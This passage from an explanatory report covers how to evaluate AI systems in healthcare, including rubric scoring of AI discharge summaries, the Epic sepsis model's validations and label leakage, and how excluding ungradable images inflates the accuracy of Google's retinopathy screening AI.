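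The final report should give the worst cases along with the average. Kornblith's reviewers rated the potential harm of each error from 0 to 7. The mean was only 0.57, but three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. A hospital that saw only the mean wouldn't know about those three errors, which matter most to its decision.

If scoring a summary takes 15 minutes, two raters need 25 hours in total to score 50 summaries each. Automated scoring can reduce this work. *UW Health* (WisBusiness, 2026) announces a free tool, developed by a Wisconsin health system with Epic's help, that checks AI summaries against the patient's record. A hospital that uses such a tool should first compare its scores with those of human raters on some of the hospital's own records. User error reports can't replace scoring, partly because feedback tends to fall after a pilot, as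 *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) found at a European hospital.

### One discharge summary scored both ways

In an invented example, a 71-year-old man spends five days in hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer. His doctors stop his blood thinner and ask his family doctor to repeat a blood count within a week. The AI's discharge summary describes the ulcer, the treatment and the recovery clearly and in the right order. But it lists the blood thinner among the medicines to continue, leaves out the repeat blood count, and mentions a family history of bowel cancer that is not in the record.

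A busy doctor reads it, finds it clear and complete, and gives it 8 out of 10. Two raters with the full record and a list of criteria mark it as follows:

| Criterion | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for admission is correct | Yes | Yes |
| Diagnosis and treatment are correct | Yes | Yes |
| Test results are correct | Yes | Yes |
| Medicine list matches the final prescription | No (fatal) | No (fatal) |
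| Follow-up instructions are complete | No | Yes |
| Every statement has support in the record | No | No |
| Sections are in the required order | Yes | Yes |
| Length is within the limit | Yes | Yes |

Rater 1 gives five passes out of eight and Rater 2 gives six, for an average of 69%. That is not far below 8 out of 10, and the summary could still pass if it were judged on the average alone. It fails because it tells a patient to take a medicine the doctors had stopped, which the team had decided beforehand to count as a fatal error.

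The raters disagree about follow-up because Rater 2 saw an appointment in the summary and stopped checking. The team can fix this by changing the criterion to "Lists every test and appointment that the doctors ordered". The team could not tell from a single score of 8 what to fix in either the summary or the scoring.

Across 50 summaries, the result might be "92% of criteria met, with fatal errors in 2 of 50". By the same reasoning as for clean runs, the true fatal error rate could plausibly be as high as about 12%.

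A medicine error is a realistic example. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, 88% of AI discharge summaries followed the required layout, but the accuracy of medication details remained a critical problem. The experts' overall scores were strongly associated with their content scores, so overall scores have some value, at least from experts who have also judged the details.

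### Faults that fixed tests miss

Written criteria can only catch the faults somebody thought of. This is a serious weakness even in the automatic tests that programmers often use to judge code, which give the same verdict every time. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared such tests with expert review. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, without seeing the tests that human programmers had written for them. It passed all the tests for a task 38% of the time. METR's reviewers examined its code for 15 of the tasks and judged that none of it was ready for the project to use.

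Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. The reviewers estimated that code that passed the tests would still take a person an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original programmer spent on the whole task. These projects have unusually high standards, so the same code might be acceptable elsewhere.

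In what METR called a "holistic" review, expert reviewers marked each piece of code yes or no for five kinds of fault, rather than giving one overall verdict: wrong core functionality, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting problems and other quality issues. Under a fixed rule, code counted as ready only if it had none of these faults. The reviewers found faults that the automatic tests weren't designed to detect.

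The August comparison included no human code, so nobody knows how many human solutions the reviewers would have rejected. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) did include human code. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by AI and 47 written by humans, without knowing who or what had written them. Their projects had already accepted all 47 human changes, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them.

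METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34% approval, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%. Without the 47 human changes, METR would have blamed the AI for some rejections caused by strict or inconsistent reviewers. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human programmers, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

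Fixed tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to confirm one specific change, and such tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 tasks it checked, but people had already screened that benchmark for it.

### How expert judgement should enter

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl asked whether experts should combine evidence in their heads or use a formula or fixed rule. The first method is clinical judgement, as Meehl used the term, and the second is mechanical judgement. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour and found that mechanical judgement was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical judgement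 was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinical judgement in 6% to 16%.

A rule needs inputs, and experts may be the only people who can supply them. Hillel Einhorn showed this in *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination* (1972). Three pathologists examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was usually fatal at the time. They rated nine features of each sample and then rated its overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but formulas that combined the feature ratings modestly predicted survival.

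These studies concern predictions about people, so they are indirect evidence about scoring AI output. They support having experts judge each criterion and using a rule chosen in advance to turn their marks into a result. Experts are needed because recognising a dangerous medicine list takes medical knowledge. For discharge summaries, the rule could be that a summary fails if either rater reports a fatal error, unless a third rater checks the record and finds the report mistaken.

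The form should also have room for faults that nobody predicted, perhaps in a final question such as "Is there any other reason you would not sign this?" Meehl accepted that experts should sometimes overrule a formula, as when it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight but the expert knows he has just broken his leg. The risk is that experts will claim such exceptions too often and go back to judging by overall impression. Asking them to write down the specific fault makes this less likely, because a second rater can check it against the record. If the fault is real and serious, the summary fails, and the team adds the fault to the criteria before scoring the next batch.

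## Defining success and its timing: sepsis prediction models

Two raters can agree on every score and still measure the wrong thing if their criteria count useless results as successes. With prediction systems, this mistake often involves timing, because a correct warning is of little use once people have already acted.

Sepsis models are the best-documented example. Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and quick treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives. Its early symptoms are vague, so doctors would benefit from a system that warned them before they suspected sepsis.

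### How Epic built its first model

Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 as part of its medical records software. Every 15 to 20 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold their hospital has chosen. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. Its inputs include antibiotics. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

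To train the model, Epic had to label which past patients had sepsis and when it began. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the company identified cases from billing records, although hospitals bill for sepsis inconsistently. It set the start of each case as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who evaluated the model, objected that Epic had built it to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, even though they miss some cases.

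Epic's information sheet listed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model before outside researchers had adequately evaluated it.

### The 2021 validation and Epic's reply

Singh and his colleagues carried out an external validation, which means testing a model at a site, and on people, not used to build it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The AUROC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the results were:

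| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33%, so it missed 67% of sepsis cases. Its specificity was 83% and its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Epic disputed the study. It told MedCity News (2021) that the researchers had ignored the fine-tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. In the statement Jercich quotes, Epic added that the threshold was low and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

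A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of the cases. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The first version used the same weights at every hospital, so a hospital could adjust the threshold and choose who received the alerts, but it couldn't change how the model ranked patients.

The 183 patients are better evidence for the model. They had sepsis, the model flagged them, and their doctors had not given antibiotics promptly. But the model flagged 6,971 patients in all, or 38 for each of the 183, and nobody knows how often doctors would have acted on the alerts.

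Epic's best defence is that people disagree about what sepsis is. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and said the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic later stressed that sepsis has no single accepted definition, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022).

The choice of definition can matter a great deal. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored the second version of Epic's model on the same 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts under three standard definitions:

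| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |

Changing the definition alone moved the AUROC by 0.09. The 2021 study's result was 0.13 below the bottom of Epic's range, so the definition could plausibly explain much of that difference. The AUROC also varied by site, from 0.65 to 0.84, when researchers later scored the model's first version at four health systems using Sepsis-3. Epic's original figures may therefore have been accurate for its own definition and sites, but a hospital still couldn't learn from them whether the model could warn its doctors of anything they hadn't already noticed.

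### Label leakage: one set of patients, three results

A later study at Michigan addressed that question. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) evaluated the first version of the model three times on 77,582 hospitalisations, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. Each time, they gave every patient the highest score the model had produced before a cutoff time, and they changed only the cutoff between evaluations.

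| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 figure includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. It shows that very ill people eventually get high scores, but a high score is useless as a warning once sepsis has begun.

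Stopping the count when a patient meets the criteria does not fully solve this problem. Suppose a doctor examines a feverish patient at 14:00, suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The antibiotics are one of the model's inputs, so at 14:20 its score rises above the threshold. At 15:00 the patient's results meet the formal criteria. An evaluator who counts every score before 15:00 will record a success with 40 minutes' warning, although the doctor learned nothing from the alert.

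This is label leakage, in which a model uses information that exists only because someone already suspects the answer. The example is typical of the Michigan data: in 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis) before the patient met the criteria. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the patient met them.

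When the researchers excluded scores calculated after the first such order, the AUROC dropped to 0.47, about the same as guessing. The PPV was 5%, about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis (4.9%). The model flagged about one in five patients, whether or not they had sepsis.

Leakage may not account for the whole drop. Any model has less information to use early in a hospital stay, and the typical record contained 22 orders when treatment began, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used mainly vital signs, nursing scores and medical history. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If having less data lowered the Epic model's AUROC by the same 0.09, leakage explains the remaining 0.06 of its 0.15 drop.

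The method may also have made the model look slightly worse than it was. Patients without sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours, while half of those with sepsis met the criteria within about 5 hours. Longer records give more chances of a high score, so taking each patient's highest score tends to raise the scores of patients without sepsis, which may help explain an AUROC below 0.5.

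The AUROC was still just 0.55 when the researchers used only orders for antibiotics and fluids as the stopping point, leaving out test orders. This addresses the objection that ordering a test doesn't mean a doctor has recognised sepsis. A lactate test might be routine, and an alert might still prompt someone to start antibiotics sooner. However much of the drop came from leakage, the first version gave Michigan's doctors almost no advance warning.

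Leakage can affect other kinds of prediction. A bank might test a fraud model on old cases whose input data include whether an investigator had opened a file. The model would do well by flagging customers whom investigators already suspected. To check for this, the bank would have to delete everything recorded after the first sign of suspicion and test the model again.

### What version 2 fixed

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the billing-based definition with Sepsis-3, which requires signs of both infection and organ dysfunction. The new model combines many decision trees, and each hospital system can train it on its own past patients. Epic also addressed the concern about antibiotics as an input, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the new version on 227,091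 encounters in four health systems, all of which had trained it locally:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians first suspected sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
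| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

This time the developer's claim held up. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the four health systems measured 0.82 to 0.92. The new version also beat the old one at every site. Most importantly, its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. In the cases it caught, it warned a median of 1.4 hours before clinicians' first order at Emory and 7.1 hours before at Michigan, the shortest and longest medians among the sites.

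Dutta and colleagues also found little or no loss in performance when they counted only predictions made before the orders for antibiotics or blood cultures. Counting only those made before the first lactate order reduced the AUROC under Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75, but the model's average precision rose, which suggests that the mix of patients had also changed. The second version therefore seems to depend far less on doctors' suspicions, though the lactate result leaves some doubt.

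The thresholds show why a hospital can't copy another's settings. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of the cases at Michigan, while Emory could catch the same share with a threshold of 37. At 37, Michigan would have missed more of its cases. The researchers suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is more common in specialist centres such as Michigan's.

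The study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises that the model's scores are unreliable in that situation. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. That may be too harsh, since no system can give much warning of sepsis that appears within an hour of arrival. But a hospital director who reads "60% sensitivity" will probably assume it applies to everyone with sepsis.

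Sepsis-3 also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated, because researchers calculating it from electronic records count only patients who received cultures and antibiotics. The study therefore couldn't measure whether the model would have caught the patients who most needed it. The alerts were also live during the study, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that make a patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, although the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch.

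Many hospitals do not yet have these improvements. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 were still using the original.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

The AUROCs above count each patient once. That is natural for a diagnosis, but this model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, and the median patient at Michigan had 93 predictions.

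Suppose a patient arrives on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday evening. The model raises one alarm each day, the last on Thursday afternoon. This counts as one correct flag if the model is scored per patient. If it is scored per prediction, with success defined as sepsis within the next 12 hours, the same alarms count as three false and one true. The second score is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to answer each alarm.

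When researchers counted every prediction at the four systems, the AUROC for predicting sepsis within 12 hours was 0.75 to 0.85, but the PPV was only 3% to 5%. At Michigan, one in 35 high scores was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Counting every prediction exaggerates the number of interruptions, though, because a score that stays high for two hours counts eight times, and few hospitals would page a nurse each time.

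Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two methods on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area, using version 2 of the model without local training. The AUROC was 0.86 when evaluated per patient and 0.62 when evaluated per prediction. There were about 6 false alarms for every true one when evaluated per patient, and about 24 when evaluated per prediction.

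Per-patient scoring made the model look more accurate than it was. For patients with sepsis, the researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay. The median stay for those patients was under 5 hours, compared with nearly 7 days for patients with sepsis, which left little time for a false alarm. In the older Michigan data, the patients without sepsis had long stays, so the same method probably had the opposite effect.

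The 0.62 is also a stricter measure than the per-prediction figures from the four systems. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so the model can't raise the average just by producing higher scores in the first hours, when sepsis is most common.

The right method depends on how the hospital responds to an alarm. Counting patients makes sense if an alarm puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay. If a nurse goes to the bedside for each alarm, the hospital should count the alarms its software will actually deliver after applying any rule that silences repeats. Such rules can lower performance. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each alarm, the average AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm often silenced a later true one.

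### Prevalence and the number of false alarms

PPV falls with prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, as the earlier example of a system moving between hospitals showed. If *s* is sensitivity, *c* is specificity and *p* is prevalence, then

PPV = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

The numerator is the share of all patients correctly flagged as cases, and the denominator adds the false alarms to that share. The table applies Michigan's results for version 2 (sensitivity 0.60, specificity 0.83) to 1,000 patients at three levels of prevalence.

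| Prevalence | Patients with sepsis | Correct flags | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 167 | 7% |
| 4.1% | 41 | 25 | 163 | 13% |
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 136 | 47% |

In a pilot in an intensive care unit where 20% of patients develop sepsis, nearly half the alarms would be correct. Across the whole hospital, where 4.1% do, only one in eight would be correct, because there would be far fewer true alarms per 1,000 patients and about as many false ones.

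The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they often don't. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), but the PPV was lower in the older group (14% against 23%). If sensitivity and specificity had been the same in both groups, the older group's PPV would have been much higher. Many older patients without sepsis had other serious problems that raised their scores, so specificity was only 68%, compared with 99% in the younger group. The intensive care unit in the example might have the same problem, in which case its PPV would be well below 47%.

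AUROC doesn't depend directly on prevalence, but it does depend on how easy the non-cases are to recognise. About two-thirds of the encounters in Dutta and colleagues' study were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted. Across all encounters the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89, but among patients admitted from the emergency department it was 0.75. A test that includes thousands of easy non-cases, such as people with sprained ankles, will produce a high AUROC even if the model performs poorly on the wards. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that an earlier study of the model's first version, covering more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, also found worse performance where patients were sicker and sepsis was more common.

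The acceptable PPV depends on what staff must do about each alarm. At Michigan, version 2 at 60% sensitivity would flag about 50 new patients a day, of whom about seven would have sepsis. If a nurse needs five minutes to check each patient, that is roughly four hours a day, or 36 minutes per case found. Many hospitals would accept that for a disease that killed 7% of Michigan's sepsis patients in hospital, provided the alerts improve treatment. They would be less willing if each false alarm led to unnecessary antibiotics, or if staff became so used to false alarms that they ignored true ones.

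Raising the threshold doesn't remove the problem. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the PPV never exceeded 50%, even at scores that few patients reached.

### What to settle before looking at the results

Like the criteria for scoring summaries, the method for scoring predictions should be fixed in advance, because the same predictions can produce an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.47 depending on the method. A hospital should write down four decisions before it calculates anything.

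A definition of success should begin with the outcome. A standard definition such as Sepsis-3 allows comparison with other hospitals, but the onset time it assigns may not suit the model's purpose. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read patient histories and chose treatment times that differed from the Sepsis-3 onset times. The hospital can have two doctors review a random sample of records, including those of patients who never received antibiotics, to find cases that the automatic definition misses.

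The hospital must then set the moment of prediction, which should be the last moment when a warning could still change what someone does. For sepsis, a sensible rule is to count only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test. The plan should also cover patients without a usable score. Counting them as missed and reporting their number separately keeps them in the results.

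The unit of counting should match how staff will use the system, such as one count per alarm that reaches a nurse. Last, the hospital has to set the expected prevalence, which it can estimate from last year's records for the wards where it plans to use the model. A vendor's figures are a poor substitute for this local work. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026), a review of 34 studies of sepsis models, found an average AUROC of 0.91 but estimated that a similar model in a new setting could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.66 to 0.98.

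With these decisions made, the hospital can calculate the performance it needs from the model. Suppose 3% of its ward patients develop sepsis, it wants to catch 60% of them, and its nurses can check eight flagged patients for each case found. Of 1,000 patients, 30 will have sepsis, and the model must flag 18 of them. Eight checks per case allows 144 flags in total, so at most 126 of the 970 patients without sepsis can trigger a false alarm, which requires a specificity of at least 87%. At 60% sensitivity, version 2's specificity was below 87% at Michigan and above it at the other three systems.

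Prevalence also determines how long the test must run. A pilot with 200 patients would include about six cases of sepsis, too few to measure sensitivity. To estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within about 10 percentage points, the hospital needs around 100 cases, which means about 3,300 patients. If sepsis is half as common as expected, the hospital will need twice as many patients, and the model will need a specificity of about 94% instead of 87% to keep to eight checks per case.

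## Testing on the inputs the system will receive

A hospital that defines success well and counts the right alarms can still get a misleading result if it tests a system on cleaner data than the system will receive in use. People preparing a test often leave out the blurred photographs, half-empty records and old equipment that are part of ordinary work.

AI screening for diabetic eye disease is a good case to study because Google has published results for its system on stored photographs, in Thai clinics and in routine use in India. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness if not treated in time. In a screening programme, a nurse or technician photographs the retina, and a person or an AI system grades the damage as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage). Patients with moderate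 or worse damage usually go to an eye specialist. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, so an automatic grader could be very useful there.

### How clean data raise a score

The simplest way to clean test data is to remove bad inputs. Researchers call a retinal photograph ungradable if it is too blurred, dark or incomplete to judge. *Replication study* (2018), an attempt to reproduce Google's original results, cites an estimate that 75% of the images in one large public collection are gradable. A developer who tests only on those images doesn't learn how the system handles the other quarter. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites a count of about 31 studies from low- and middle-income countries that excluded ungradable images from their results.

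Records also become more complete and accurate with time. Last year's patient files include test results that arrived overnight and corrections that staff made before discharge. A system running at 2 p.m. has only what someone has entered by then. A fair test requires reconstructing the record as it stood at that moment, including any missing entries.

Testing at a single site with a single camera is a third source of inflated results, especially if the site is an eye hospital with experienced photographers. Other sites may even take a different number of pictures. The system in *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* was designed for one photograph centred on the macula, the middle of the retina, but the fieldworkers who supplied its images took two or more.

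Finally, researchers need a right answer to score against, so they may drop cases on which experts disagree. Suppose they drop 50 of 1,000 cases and the system is right on 95% of the rest. If it would have got all 50 wrong, its accuracy on the full 1,000 is about 90%. Some of the dropped cases may have no clear answer, so a fair report gives the number dropped and both percentages.

### The Thai validation on stored photographs

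*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested Google's system on 25,326 gradable images from Thailand's national screening programme. The test was demanding in that the images came from 13 health regions and several types of camera, and Google had not developed the system on Thai patients. The system's sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy was 97%, compared with 73% for the Thai doctors, nurses and technicians who had graded the same images.

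But the original set had 29,943 images. The researchers excluded the 4,595 (15%) that the Thai graders, the system or both had judged ungradable, along with images showing other retinal diseases. They acknowledge that both exclusions may have inflated the system's performance.

The researchers also measured the effect of assuming that agreed answers are right. A panel of specialists had decided the correct grade mainly where the system and the Thai grader disagreed. To check the rest, the panel examined a random 5% of the cases on which the two agreed, and confirmed the shared answer on moderate or worse retinopathy 96.2% of the time. The researchers then estimated what the results would have been if the panel had examined everything:

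| | System | Thai graders |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, as first calculated | 97% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, adjusted | 86% | 61% |
| Specificity, as first calculated | 96% | 98% |
| Specificity, adjusted | 93% | 96% |

A small error rate can have this large an effect because most people in a screening programme are healthy. Suppose 10,000 photographs include 1,000 known cases, of which the system finds 968. If the system and the human grader both missed another 123 cases among the 9,000 apparently healthy photographs, they were wrong about only 1.4% of those. But counting these cases raises the system's misses from 32 to 155 and lowers its sensitivity from 97% to 86% (968 out of 1,123). The system still outperformed the human graders after the adjustment, so a buyer choosing between them would make the same decision, but the buyer's estimate of how many cases the system would miss would change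 greatly.

### The same system in Thai clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use the system in eleven Thai clinics and interviewed them about it. Nurses had previously sent the photographs to a specialist elsewhere and waited up to ten weeks for a result. The AI could in principle return a result in under ten minutes.

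Google designed its medical AI to reject photographs below a certain quality, to keep its answers accurate. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. In some clinics they left the ceiling lights on, according to the AI researcher Andrew Ng in *From Proof of Concept to Production*. One nurse who couldn't capture a whole retina took two partial pictures and wanted a diagnosis from the pair.

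When the system rejected an image, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This frustrated nurses when they thought the photograph showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted.

Slow internet connections caused a separate problem that no test on stored images could have revealed. The system ran on remote servers, and Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* gives an upload time of 60 to 90 seconds per image. With one image per eye, uploaded one at a time, a clinic could screen at most 20 to 30 patients an hour. One nurse told the researchers that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients".

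As a result, Google changed the rule that the system automatically referred every patient whose image was ungradable. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began to review those images alongside the patient's records instead. Beede also reports that nurses could identify a positive result immediately, which led to quicker referrals.

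Two years later, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported the accuracy results from screening 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the system had an accuracy of 94.7%, a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The retinal specialists who checked its work had about the same specificity but a sensitivity of 84.8%.

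The two teams' results probably differ because they measured different things. The system was usually right about whether a patient had sight-threatening disease, but it also often failed to give an answer, and a clinic needs to know both. The dates don't fit the explanation that the system failed early and was later repaired. The study enrolled patients from December 2018 to March 2020, so it had finished before Beede and colleagues published their findings, and Google did the fieldwork alongside a study of the system's performance.

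The 94.7% also excludes people whose eyes staff could not photograph at all. The study referred 31.5% of its patients to a specialist, some of them only because of ungradable images or poor eyesight. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists who looked at 602 of the referred images thought only 64% needed referral. A retinal specialist also checked every image, which few clinics could arrange. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022) adds that nobody had yet validated solutions to the slow internet or the problems with cameras and operators.

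### The arithmetic of exclusion

Suppose a system has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity on gradable images, and 20% of images are ungradable. These accuracy figures are realistic. *From validation to public health impact* (Chen and Chen, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 34 real-world studies that found 94% sensitivity and 89% specificity on gradable images.

If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and it is equally common among those with gradable and ungradable images, the 800 patients with gradable images include 80 who are ill and 720 who are not. The system flags 76 of the 80 and correctly leaves 648 of the 720 unflagged. The other 200 patients include 20 who are ill, and the programme's result depends on what the clinic does with those 200.

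| | Gradable images only | All patients, ungradable not referred | All patients, ungradable referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 76 of 80 = 95% | 76 of 100 = 76% | 96 of 100 = 96% |
| Specificity | 648 of 720 = 90% | 828 of 900 = 92% | 648 of 900 = 72% |
| Patients referred | 148 | 148 | 348 |
| Referred patients who are ill | 51% | 51% | 28% |

If the clinic sends the 200 home, it misses 24 ill patients instead of four. If it refers them all, it catches nearly all the ill patients but more than doubles the number of people sent to a specialist, and nearly three quarters of them do not have the disease. In general, if a share *u* of images is ungradable, the first policy multiplies sensitivity by (1 − *u*) and the second multiplies specificity by (1 − *u*).

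The assumption that patients with ungradable images are no more likely to be ill than others is probably too optimistic. Chen and Chen point out that cataracts, small pupils and old age make retinas harder to photograph. If disease were twice as common among the patients with ungradable images, 33 of the 100 ill patients would be in that group. Sending everyone in that group home would then lower sensitivity to 63%.

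A clinic can also retake the picture, use drops to widen the pupil, or ask a person to look at the image. Tran and colleagues describe a US study in which staff at primary care sites, most of them new to retinal photography, got usable images from 90% of patients at the first attempt. Using drops where necessary raised this to 97%, close to the 98% at eye clinics. Drops and retakes take time, so the pilot should include them only if the clinic will actually use them.

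### Results from routine use in India

By 2025, Google's system had screened more than 600,000 people in southern India. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 4,537 patients from 45 sites, with one photograph each. US eye specialists graded the same photographs.

The system remained accurate on gradable images, with 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity for severe or proliferative retinopathy. It graded four patients with severe or proliferative disease as moderate, but that grade also leads to referral, so all four would have reached a specialist.

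The system still could not grade 20.9% of the photographs for retinopathy, compared with 13.1% for the specialists. At least 351 of the photographs it rejected, or 37%, were ones the specialists could grade. It rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60, compared with 14.9% from everyone else. If each photograph alone had determined whether the patient was referred, the system would have referred more than a third of the sample, more than half of them because of poor image quality.

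Staff could take up to three photographs of each eye, and used drops if none was gradable, so fewer than 20.9% of patients may have left without a result. Brant and colleagues explain that the threshold for rejecting images favours accurate grading, but that an institution could change it. A less strict threshold would reject fewer images and probably produce more wrong answers. The study also excluded photographs on which the three graders could not agree, so it may have missed some of the hardest cases.

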